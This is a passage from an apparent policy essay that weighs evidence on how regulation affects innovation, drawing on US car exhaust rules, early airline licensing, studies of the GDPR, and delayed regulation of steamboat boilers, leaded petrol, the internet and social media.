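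Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the benefits of the limits that applied from 2004 to 2016 were 10 to 15 times the costs. Introducing them a year earlier would have been worth another $20–30 billion. But the limits were an inefficient way to clean the air, because most of the pollution comes from old cars, and raising the price of new cars encourages people to keep old ones longer. Charging higher registration fees for dirtier vehicles would have brought gains of around $300 billion, although poorer households would have paid many of the fees.

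Official estimates for the whole Clean Air Act are even more favourable. EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*, which Congress required, compared actual pollution with a model in which controls stayed as they were in 1970. It estimated that 205,000 more Americans would have died early without the Act. Its central estimate of benefits is $22.2 trillion in 1990 dollars, within a range of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion, against direct costs of $523 billion. EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2011) estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Act would bring almost $2 trillion in benefits in 2020 alone, at a cost of $65 billion.

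These figures include power stations and factories, so we can't use them to measure what the car rules achieved on their own. EPA also left out any damage to innovation, the loss that critics of regulation worry about. At the low end of the range, benefits exceed direct costs by about $5.1 trillion. For the Act to have done more harm than good, it would have had to destroy more than that amount of innovation in 20 years. That amount is close to the American economy's output in 1990.

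The reliability of these totals is disputed. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) concluded that economists cannot yet reliably compare the Act's total benefits and costs. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone when it writes new rules (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency said its earlier figures were too uncertain. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but leaving the benefits out in effect counts them as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

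### Licences that made people willing to fly

Carmakers mostly fought the exhaust rules because a cleaner exhaust did little for the person who bought the car. Airline passengers, by contrast, care a great deal about safety, and in the early 1920s American aircraft makers and airlines asked the federal government to regulate them. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, said no other industry wanted to be regulated.

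At the time, anyone could buy a surplus army aeroplane and sell rides in it, and no federal law required a licence or an inspection. Crashes by travelling stunt pilots frightened passengers, insurers and investors away from careful operators too. Some states had begun to write their own rules, so an airline could have faced different requirements in each state.

Careless operators can ruin a market for everyone, as an invented example shows. A flight costs a careful operator $30 to provide and a careless one $20. Passengers would pay $40 for a flight they knew was safe, but only $10 for one they knew was dangerous. If half the operators are careful and passengers can't tell which, a flight is worth $25 to them on average, so the careful operators lose money and close. Passengers will then pay no more than $10, because they know only careless operators are left, and those close too. If a licence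 adds $2 to the cost of each flight but keeps careless operators out, passengers will pay up to $40 for a flight that costs $32, and the market can exist. L is then negative in the inequality L > s × D, because the rule adds to innovation instead of reducing it.

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required federal licences for pilots and aircraft in interstate commerce. Pilots had to pass medical and flying tests, and aircraft had to pass an airworthiness inspection. The Department of Commerce also wrote traffic rules, investigated accidents and took charge of the lights and radio beacons along the main routes.

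Airline traffic grew from about 6,000 passengers in 1926 to roughly 400,000 in 1930. Safety took longer to improve, and 1929 was one of American airlines' worst years for crashes. The death rate then fell from nearly 30 passengers per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930 to about three in 1940.

The licensing rules probably caused only part of this. A 1925 law had let the Post Office pay private airlines to carry mail, which gave them a steady income. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying fashionable. In the 1930s airlines bought much better aircraft, such as the Douglas DC-3, and radio navigation improved. The beacons were a public investment that a government could have made without licensing anyone. Comparing licensed pilots with the unlicensed ones who flew within a single state would not show how much licensing helped, because careful pilots were probably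 more likely to get a licence.

The traffic figures show that early safety rules did not stop the industry from growing. The industry asked for the rules, which is some evidence that they helped, though established companies can also like licences because they keep out cheap competitors. The safety motive seems stronger here, because the competitors were barnstormers flying surplus biplanes.

### Why the exhaust rules worked

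The EPA could measure compliance in grams per mile, using the same laboratory test for every car. This let the agency set a demanding target without knowing how to build an engine, and it let a supplier such as Engelhard prove a sceptical customer wrong. But a fixed test also invites cheating. Volkswagen later programmed cars to run cleanly only during tests, and the resulting scandal involved payments of $22 billion.

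Companies were free to choose how to cut emissions, so Honda could try a new engine while General Motors worked on catalytic converters. If Congress had required the best technology available in 1970, it might have locked in engine adjustments that wasted fuel.

The deadlines could be postponed, which kept a deadline set too early from shutting down the industry. But flexible deadlines also reward companies for stalling. Chrysler spent only 10–16% as much on emissions research as Ford or General Motors, according to Chen and colleagues, and some people suspected it was counting on a delay. The interim limits reduced this problem by requiring every company to meet a standard in 1975.

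Congress also knew what harm it was trying to prevent, and a promising technology already existed. Catalytic converters were cleaning the exhaust of forklifts and mining machinery, so the task was to make them small, cheap and durable enough for cars. The same approach could fail badly on a problem that nobody has any idea how to solve.

Exhaust regulation came late. California's first limits applied to 1966 models, about 80 years after the first petrol cars and 15 years after Haagen-Smit's discovery. The case shows that strict rules can improve a mature technology, but it is little evidence of whether lawmakers can regulate a new one well. The Air Commerce Act is a closer match for AI regulation, because Congress passed it when airlines carried only a few thousand passengers a year. Even then, lawmakers did not have to predict an unfamiliar danger, because people had seen aeroplanes crash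 for two decades.

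## European data protection law and digital start-ups

Much of the best evidence on how regulation affects digital products comes from one law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018.

The law covers any information that relates to a person, including the identifying numbers that websites store in browsers. A firm needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. One is consent, which the user must actively give, for example by ticking a box. Another is a contract, as when a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. People can ask to see, correct, delete or move their data. Firms must collect no more than they need and report a breach within 72 hours, and many have to appoint a data protection officer. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Garrett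 Johnson's *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) reports 1,279 published fines by September 2022, most for €10,000 or less.

Opponents of AI regulation have good reasons to cite the GDPR. It is recent, it applies to almost every digital business, economists have studied it closely, and the same institutions later wrote the EU AI Act. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), published by the American think tank ITIF, is typical of how people use the economists' results.

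However, the GDPR came late. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes it as an extension of a 1995 directive, and websites had been selling advertising for over 20 years when it took effect in 2018. It also does not require firms to get a regulator's approval before they launch a product. The case is therefore most useful for learning how a broad rule affects small firms in an established industry.

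### A million missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell by about a third within a year. Around 600,000 apps disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, compared with the usual 100,000. App launches fell by 47.2%. The researchers estimate that the law would reduce the consumer surplus from apps by 32%, from $45.0 billion a quarter to $30.6 billion, once every available app dates from after the law.

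The apps that left account for little of this loss. Together they had about 3.3% of the market. Their developers already knew that few people used them, but nobody can know how many people will use an app before it exists.

In these data, about 5% of new apps reach 100,000 installations within a year, so 200,000 launches in a quarter would produce about 10,000 successes. A law that prevented half of those launches would eliminate no successes if developers could tell in advance which apps would fail, because they would drop only failures. It would eliminate about 5,000 if success were pure luck. The real market was close to the pure-luck case, since launches fell by 47.2% and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

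The 32% estimate assumes that an app's success is entirely luck. But successes fell somewhat less than launches, so developers must have had some idea of what would work. Allowing for this reduces the estimated loss to 17.5%. The lower figure seems better supported, although total use of the new apps fell almost as much as launches. The estimate also depends on how willingly people switch between apps. If apps are much closer substitutes than Janßen and colleagues think, the loss is about 13% even if success is entirely luck.

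A market can also have too many apps, because a new one may get most of its users by taking them from others. The researchers calculate that there were too many before the GDPR if apps' true value to users was less than 28% of the estimated value. They have little confidence in the dollar value of their estimate, so they can't rule out that there were too many.

### Google's own clear-out

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that the study lacked a control group and had missed a major cause of the exits. Google had begun removing outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps on its Play Store began to fall in late March 2018, when 116,654 disappeared in one day, almost two months before the law applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law applied. Europe also produced less than 18% of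 the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of its apps.

Janßen and colleagues looked for a control group among developers outside the EU. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers conclude that the law had effects worldwide, since it applies to anyone with European users. But a purge by Google would also have removed apps from every country.

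Janßen and colleagues' other evidence has the same weakness. Of the apps that asked for sensitive data, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. The GDPR could explain that gap, but so could Google's removal of apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy. Janßen and colleagues date those removals to 2017, while Kollnig and Binns think they happened mostly in 2018. Without Google's records, nobody can say how many of the exits the GDPR caused.

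The objection is weaker against the fall in new apps, because launches on Apple's store also halved by late 2018, which Google's cleanup of its own store can't explain. But launches on both stores had started falling in the second half of 2017, and the researchers found that developers hardly discussed the GDPR on their forums until 2018. Some of the decline probably had another cause, such as the end of a worldwide boom in apps.

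Two other sources suggest a smaller effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed about 650 German app developers and found that 8.6% had held back a finished app because of the law and 6.5% had permanently deleted one. These figures understate the effect because the survey leaves out developers who had quit and apps that nobody started. Johnson also describes a British study by Koutroumpis and colleagues, which found 12% less entry in the sectors that the data protection regulator watched most closely than in others. The GDPR very probably prevented some useful apps, but an estimate of half looks too high.

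### Investors who stayed away

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared the change in venture capital deals in the EU with the change in the US. According to Johnson, the number of European deals fell by 26% relative to the US, with the largest effects on young firms, firms that rely on data and firms that sell to consumers. Investment in European privacy and security start-ups, however, rose by 50%, according to IAPP's *Academic report*.

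Comparing the number of deals in Europe with the number in the US can count the same deal twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the US. Suppose each starts with 100 deals a month and the law moves ten from Europe to the US. Europe then has 90 and the US has 110, so Europe's deals have fallen by 18% relative to the US, although Europe lost only 10% of its deals and nobody stopped investing.

A later study deals with another weakness, which is that Europe may simply have had a bad year. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a triple difference:

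(E₁ − E₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

The analysis takes the change in deals in European industries that rely heavily on data, subtracts the change in European industries that rely on it less, and then subtracts the same difference for the US. A general European slowdown affects both groups of European industries alike, so it cancels out. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%.

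An earlier version of this study covered 97,717 deals. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), European deals led by American investors fell by 21%, which cost European firms about $1.6 billion a year. The researchers found no significant fall in deals by European investors, and the American retreat eased over time. (The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the researchers.)

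These results are much less dramatic than the claims that reach policymakers. ITIF writes that venture capital investment has fallen by 26% relative to the US since the GDPR. That figure probably comes from Jia and colleagues, who found a short-run fall of that size in the number of deals. ITIF also points to a $1.21 trillion gap in venture funding between 2015 and 2024, but the GDPR did not apply for the first three of those years. Even if American investors had withheld $1.6 billion every year from May 2018 to the end of 2024, the total would be about $11 billion, or less than 1% of the gap.

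### Google's gain

Privacy rules can also help large firms and hurt small ones. Most websites rely on outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and the GDPR makes sharing data with them riskier. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers. An earlier draft put the resulting rise in market concentration at 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained while most suppliers lost.

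By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, although *Privacy and Market Concentration* reports that they persisted in advertising. According to Johnson, regulators complained about the industry's practices but did not fine it until the end of 2020, so many websites may have gone back to sharing data as before. The rebound therefore doesn't show that websites had found a cheap way to comply, and the gain in privacy may have been temporary too.

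### What people got in return

Studies of apps, deals and suppliers estimate parts of the innovation lost because of the law, which is L in the inequality L > s × D. They do not estimate the harm that the law prevented (s × D), which in this case is mostly loss of privacy.

New apps became less intrusive. Weighted by use, the share that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, fell from 57% to 47%, although some of this continued an earlier trend. Firms also stored less data. Johnson describes a study of Microsoft's cloud service by Demirer and colleagues, which found that by the law's second year EU firms stored 26% less data relative to American firms. Storing less data leaves less for thieves to steal, but it may also lead to fewer useful products.

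Privacy is very hard to price. Janßen and colleagues used earlier estimates that each sensitive permission costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. On that basis, the improvement in apps was worth $1.13 to $11.25 per user a year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from missing apps. The loss falls to about $16 with the 17.5% estimate instead of 32%. The benefit estimate covers only the permissions that apps request, and leaves out the right to delete data, protection against breaches and everything outside apps.

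A survey of Polish students by Sobolewski and Paliński, also in Johnson's review, gives a much higher value. The students said they would pay an average of €6.50 a month, or €78 a year, for four of the rights in the GDPR. People often don't buy things they say they would pay for, and students aren't typical of Europeans. But if the true value is close to €78, it exceeds the estimated loss from apps, though the law had other costs. Norwegian students reported feeling no more in control of their data after the law than before it. The evidence doesn't settle whether the GDPR did more good than harm.

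### Does regulation explain 2% of Europe's research gap?

Some defenders of European regulation have a striking number of their own. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, attribute about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the US to regulatory stringency. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how strongly each of six factors goes with research spending as a share of GDP. A factor's share of the gap is then

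b × (US level − EU level) ÷ gap

where b is the strength of that link.

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Depth of venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Regulatory stringency | 1.7% |

For the last row, Tomić and Dragičević used the OECD's index of product market regulation, which rates barriers to competition such as licensing rules and state ownership. Privacy law does not affect a country's score, so the row does not measure the GDPR.

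The calculation has other problems. The shares add up to 155%. In a standard decomposition, the shares and the unexplained remainder must total 100%, so the remainder would be −55% and the model would be predicting a gap 55% larger than the real one. Public research spending is also part of total research spending, so the calculation partly uses research spending to explain itself. If regulation deterred investors or high-tech firms, the method would attribute the damage to venture capital or the mix of industries. The estimate of b for regulation is also slightly positive, meaning that stricter countries do a little more research, so regulation could explain some of America's lead only if the index rated the US as stricter than the EU.

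The paper's own figures put the research gap between Europe and the United States at 0.82% of GDP in 2005, about 0.80% in 2015–17 and an average of 1.22% in 2019–22. They suggest that the gap did not widen steadily, with no acceleration when the GDPR arrived, as the paper also states. This doesn't mean that the GDPR was to blame. European research spending rose from 1.98% of GDP to 2.19% over those years, and the gap grew because American spending rose faster.

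Tomić and Dragičević also counted patents in computer security and cryptography, which grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the US between 2015–17 and 2019–22. Patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which they treat as higher quality, grew faster in the EU, by 70.9% against 44.2% in the US. But this filter counts a team from Germany, France and the Netherlands as three countries and a team from California, Texas and New York as one. The count also covers only technologies that a privacy law should encourage, so it would miss an advertising start-up that closed because of the GDPR.

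*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Bradford's view that blaming the GDPR for Europe's innovation gap is too simple. She is probably right, since the gap is much older than the law and the measured losses of venture capital are small compared with it. The 2% figure adds almost nothing to her case.

### Was it the rule, the paperwork or the wording?

All parts of the GDPR took effect on the same day, so no study can cleanly separate the cost of protecting data from the cost of paperwork or unclear wording. However, each of these costs should have different observable effects.

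Paperwork is largely a fixed cost. If legal advice and record-keeping cost €20,000 a year, that is 20% of revenue for a developer who earns €100,000 and 0.2% for a firm that earns €10 million. In the German app survey, 86% of developers complained of administrative burdens, and 39% of respondents were hobbyists. Johnson cites many studies in which small firms suffered most. But in a broader survey of German firms by Blind and colleagues, large firms were more likely than small ones to report that data protection rules affected their innovation. Overall, 35.0% said the rules hampered it and 4.7% said they helped. The law also seemed to push firms towards minor improvements and away from radical ones, the reverse of what Aghion and colleagues found for French labour rules.

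The law's unclear wording also did damage. More than a third of the app developers did not know its details, and one had withdrawn several apps because the legal situation was "uncertain as well as non-transparent". *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) found similar confusion among open-source developers, although their comments on GDPR-related changes to code were more positive than those on other changes. Investors' behaviour also fits this explanation. Those who knew European law least withdrew most, and they began to return as it became more familiar. If the law had simply made start-ups less profitable, European investors should have withdrawn along with the Americans.

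Some of the law's cost came from the protection itself. Among app developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. Clearer wording would not restore that revenue, because the law was meant to limit what firms could do with people's data. The decline in cloud storage was also larger in the second year, while investors pulled back less.

The GDPR is evidence of all three costs, but a better-written law could probably have avoided much of the harm to start-ups. Tomić and Dragičević suggest simpler record-keeping for small firms, depending on their size and how sensitive their data is. Sensitivity looks like the better test, because a tiny firm can hold very sensitive medical records, and a size limit would give firms a reason to stay just below it, as the French threshold of 50 employees did.

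Changing the GDPR has proved difficult. The European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. By May 2026, eight years after the GDPR took effect, the member states' draft had deleted that change and two of the Commission's three other main reforms to the law, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026). The EDPB, the joint board of national data protection authorities, had urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, partly because it would itself create legal uncertainty (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*). In July, a lawmaker leading the European Parliament's work on the package also opposed the new definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

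## What happened when governments waited

Cochrane cites looms, cars and aeroplanes to argue that governments should wait before regulating. The argument works only if D, the harm done before anyone responds, is usually small. Steamboats, leaded petrol, the commercial internet and social media all spread for years before governments regulated them seriously, and the harm done in that time differed greatly from case to case.

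### Steamboat boilers

The first major boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, aboard the Washington. In 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a member of Congress introduced a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers. The bill did not pass, which was probably for the best, because boats on the western rivers depended on high-pressure boilers and it isn't clear that these were more dangerous than the low-pressure kind.

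Nobody knew why boilers exploded. Some engineers thought the water inside was splitting into hydrogen and oxygen, and others blamed drunken crews. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find the cause. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. By 1836 the Institute's researchers had blown up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory and several others.

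Congress passed its first safety law, *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives*, in July 1838, three months after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Under the law, a boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector $5 to look at the boilers. The inspector had to say whether they were "sound and fit for use", but the law set no test. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains that owners could also take their boats to whichever port had the most lenient inspector.

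Congress relied mainly on the courts. The law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In the first decade prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine, but six of the nine offenders later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Juries thought manslaughter too severe a charge for simple carelessness. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

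Boiler explosions should have been easy for courts to deal with, because everyone knew which boat had exploded and the victims didn't have to prove negligence. If liability failed here, relying on it alone is hard to justify for harms whose cause is less obvious.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. The new law limited a boiler's working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch. Salaried federal inspectors tested every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could put a safety valve where the crew couldn't tamper with it. A board of nine supervising inspectors wrote further rules as problems came up.

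Official figures gave 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving it still leaves a fall of about 60%. Langlois and colleagues compiled better data, covering explosions on the western rivers and allowing for the growth in travel. Adding up their yearly figures gives these totals:

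| Period | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per billion miles travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–38, before the first law took effect | About 940 | About 265 |
| 1839–52, under the first law | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–60, under the second law | 578 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was already becoming safer before Congress passed an effective law, because builders kept improving their boilers and engines. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. The 1852 law did better. There were 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 131 if the earlier trend had continued. Some of the difference may be due to better equipment, such as pumps that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was stopped. These pumps were already spreading before 1852, although the new law also required an adequate water supply.

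Waiting until 1836 produced valuable knowledge of what made boilers explode, but the further delay until 1852 added much less. In 1840 a Senate committee recommended many of the technical requirements that Congress adopted in 1852. About 1,440 people died in explosions on the western rivers from 1841 to 1852, so a law that prevented half of those deaths would have saved roughly 700 lives. There is little sign that inspection would have held the industry back, since travel grew by 36% between 1852 and 1860.

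Congress learned from the failure of its first attempt, the 1838 law, that owners shouldn't choose and pay their own inspectors. The law also required iron rods or chains in place of the ropes that worked the rudder, which made boats hard to steer, and Congress dropped that requirement in 1843. Congress could therefore partly correct a poor early law, though it took five years to fix the steering and 14 to fix the inspections.

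### Leaded petrol

Lead harmed people slowly, so its effects were harder to notice than the boiler explosions that made the front page. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a compound called tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock, in which fuel burns too early and limits an engine's power. In October 1922, a few months before leaded petrol went on sale, another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. Midgley replied that the company had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

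*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that at least 11 workers at three plants had died by late 1924, some after violent hallucinations. Needleman was a leading researcher on lead and campaigned against it, so their account is not neutral. New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

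Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales without a known case of poisoning among the public showed that leaded petrol was safe. He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, the company that made the lead additive. In a letter a week earlier, he had agreed that lead was a hazard but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use or longer exposure might still prove harmful and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service never did the further research.

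For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors did and funded all the research on the additive. Their chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and not very harmful, even though both groups could have been breathing the same fumes. Kehoe later tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, but their food and utensils also contained lead. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than people had before the industrial revolution.

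The US government made it harder to challenge the leaded petrol industry. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the fuel, which the commission described as entirely safe.

There was also an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove to a meeting of engineers in a car running on petrol with 30% alcohol, and told them that it burned cleanly and prevented knock. After the company had invested in lead, he and his boss denied that any alternative existed, a claim that *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) calls false. Alcohol was usually more expensive, and supplying it to the whole country might have been difficult. The delay therefore made fuel for powerful engines cheaper, but drivers could probably have had those engines without lead.

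The US began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s. Lead ruined catalytic converters, so the EPA made larger petrol stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974. It also limited the lead in other petrol on health grounds, and a court upheld those limits in 1976. Much of Europe finished phasing out leaded petrol only between 1998 and 2005.

The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 to 3.2 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1994, mostly because leaded petrol was phased out, according to *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)*. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young children surveyed from 1976 to 1980 had a level above 5. American health officials now act when a child's level reaches 3.5.

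Blood lead levels like these rarely cause symptoms, but they affect the brain. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled seven studies that followed 1,333 children from infancy. A rise from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise to 20 with a loss of another 1.9. By that estimate, the fall in the average from 13.7 to 3.2 would have raised a typical child's IQ by about four points. The researchers adjusted for differences between families, though such adjustments are never perfect.

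The best-known estimate of the total damage, by McFarland and colleagues, is that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or roughly 2.6 each (cited in *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide*). They estimated this from lead levels instead of testing people, so it could be well off. But even a quarter of that would be an enormous loss, and most of it is permanent.

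This case is the clearest evidence against the idea that governments can wait and learn. Fifty years passed, but for most of that time nobody independent of the industry was trying to find out whether the petrol was safe.

### The internet policy of the 1990s

The commercial internet is the best case for waiting. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, as a newspaper is for an article, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. This gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that a service is not the publisher of what its users post and may remove material it finds objectionable. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published a policy on electronic commerce, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should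 avoid unnecessary restrictions.

The growth that supporters of light regulation often credit to these two decisions began before them. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995. Even under these policies, fraud, contract and consumer protection laws applied online as they did elsewhere.

Section 230 probably mattered most to sites that depend on what users write, such as forums, review sites and social networks. If a site received ten million posts a day and one in 100,000 led to a lawsuit that cost $50,000 to defend, each day's posts would lead to 100 lawsuits and $5 million in legal costs, even if the site won every case. A small company could not survive those costs, so it would have to screen every post or stop accepting them.

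Internet platforms did not necessarily need protection as broad as Section 230 to grow. Section 230 has never covered copyright. Under a separate 1998 law, a site is generally protected from copyright claims only if it removes infringing material when the owner complains, and YouTube still became one of the largest sites in the world. In 2000 the European Union adopted a similar rule for most kinds of illegal content, and Swedes went online about as fast as Americans. Europe produced far fewer large platforms, which fits the claim that Section 230 helped, but American firms also had more venture capital and a larger market that shared one language.

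The government also helped build the internet before it stepped back. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the US military funded the early research and test networks. In 1974 researchers published the protocols that let different networks exchange data, and anyone could build on them. The National Science Foundation then ran the main long-distance network, encouraged its regional networks to find commercial customers, and handed the infrastructure to private companies in 1995. Engineers set technical standards through open discussion, so a start-up didn't need permission from a phone company to offer a new service. Industry took the lead after about three decades of public investment, so the hands-off policy doesn't deserve credit for what that investment made possible.

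Still, the government's treatment of encryption suggests that stricter regulation could have done real damage. Until about 2000, the US restricted exports of software with strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. Vermeer reports some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway, and companies deliberately built weak versions into their products, which left security flaws that persisted long after the restrictions ended.

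Waiting did have drawbacks. A National Research Council report discussed likely problems with ethics, intellectual property and regulation as early as 1994, and spam, fraud, piracy and the tracking of users followed. Governments responded piecemeal. The US passed laws on children's privacy in 1998 and spam in 2003, and Europe adopted the GDPR much later. Some early technical choices were harder to change. Vermeer suggests that a different design for the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numbers, might have made government censorship more difficult, but that nobody could easily redesign the system once this was clear, an example of the Collingridge dilemma. A later law could at least stop most of the other harms from continuing, though, and waiting gave people many useful services much sooner.

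### Social media

Social media companies grew under the same policy, but the harm from waiting is harder to measure. The evidence so far supports weaker claims than the common one that these companies are to blame for depression in teenagers and political division.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so researchers could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not yet. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin reported in 2022 that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Participants' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations and their political views became somewhat less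 polarised, but they also knew less about the news. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. After three months, the researchers detected no change in polarisation.

These are good studies, and they show that social media makes some people's lives slightly worse on average, but not how much of the rise in teenage depression it caused. The experiments covered adults for weeks or months, while everyone else kept using the sites. A small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority. In surveys of teenagers, heavy users tend to be unhappier, but that may be because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

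Delaying these services would have deprived users of something they value. In Allcott's experiment, a typical user wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks. But people may use a service mainly because their friends do. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students about TikTok. The students wanted an average of $59 to leave for four weeks if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. If those answers are accurate, the amount people want for leaving alone overstates what they gain from the service existing.

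Companies hold much of the best evidence. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that 32% of teenage girls surveyed by Instagram's own researchers said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The survey doesn't prove that Instagram caused the problem, but parents and regulators learned of the results only because an employee copied the files.

By the time many Americans wanted new rules for technology companies, they disagreed about what those rules should be. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*. The parties' views diverged after the 2016 election. Democrats wanted to narrow Section 230, which protects sites from liability for what users post, to push sites to remove more harmful posts. Republicans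 wanted changes that would discourage sites from removing conservative posts. In 2018 Congress narrowed the protection for sites that help sex traffickers, but a 2021 bill on health misinformation stalled.

The companies had also become rich enough to lobby against rules that threatened their advertising, and billions of people had built habits and friendships around their sites. Constitutional protection for speech limited what Congress could do in any case, so an earlier American law might not have gone much further. The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and Australia began barring under-16s from major platforms in December 2025. These laws came about 20 years after Facebook opened, and it is too soon to know how much good they will do.

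### When waiting is cheap and when it is costly

| Case | First warning | Serious rules | Harm in between | What the delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | 1852 | About 2,500 explosion deaths on the western rivers from 1825 | An understanding of why boilers explode |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | From the 1970s | Lower IQ for much of the population | Cheaper fuel for powerful engines |
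| Commercial internet | 1994 | Piecemeal from 1998 | Spam, fraud, piracy and lost privacy | Faster growth of new services |
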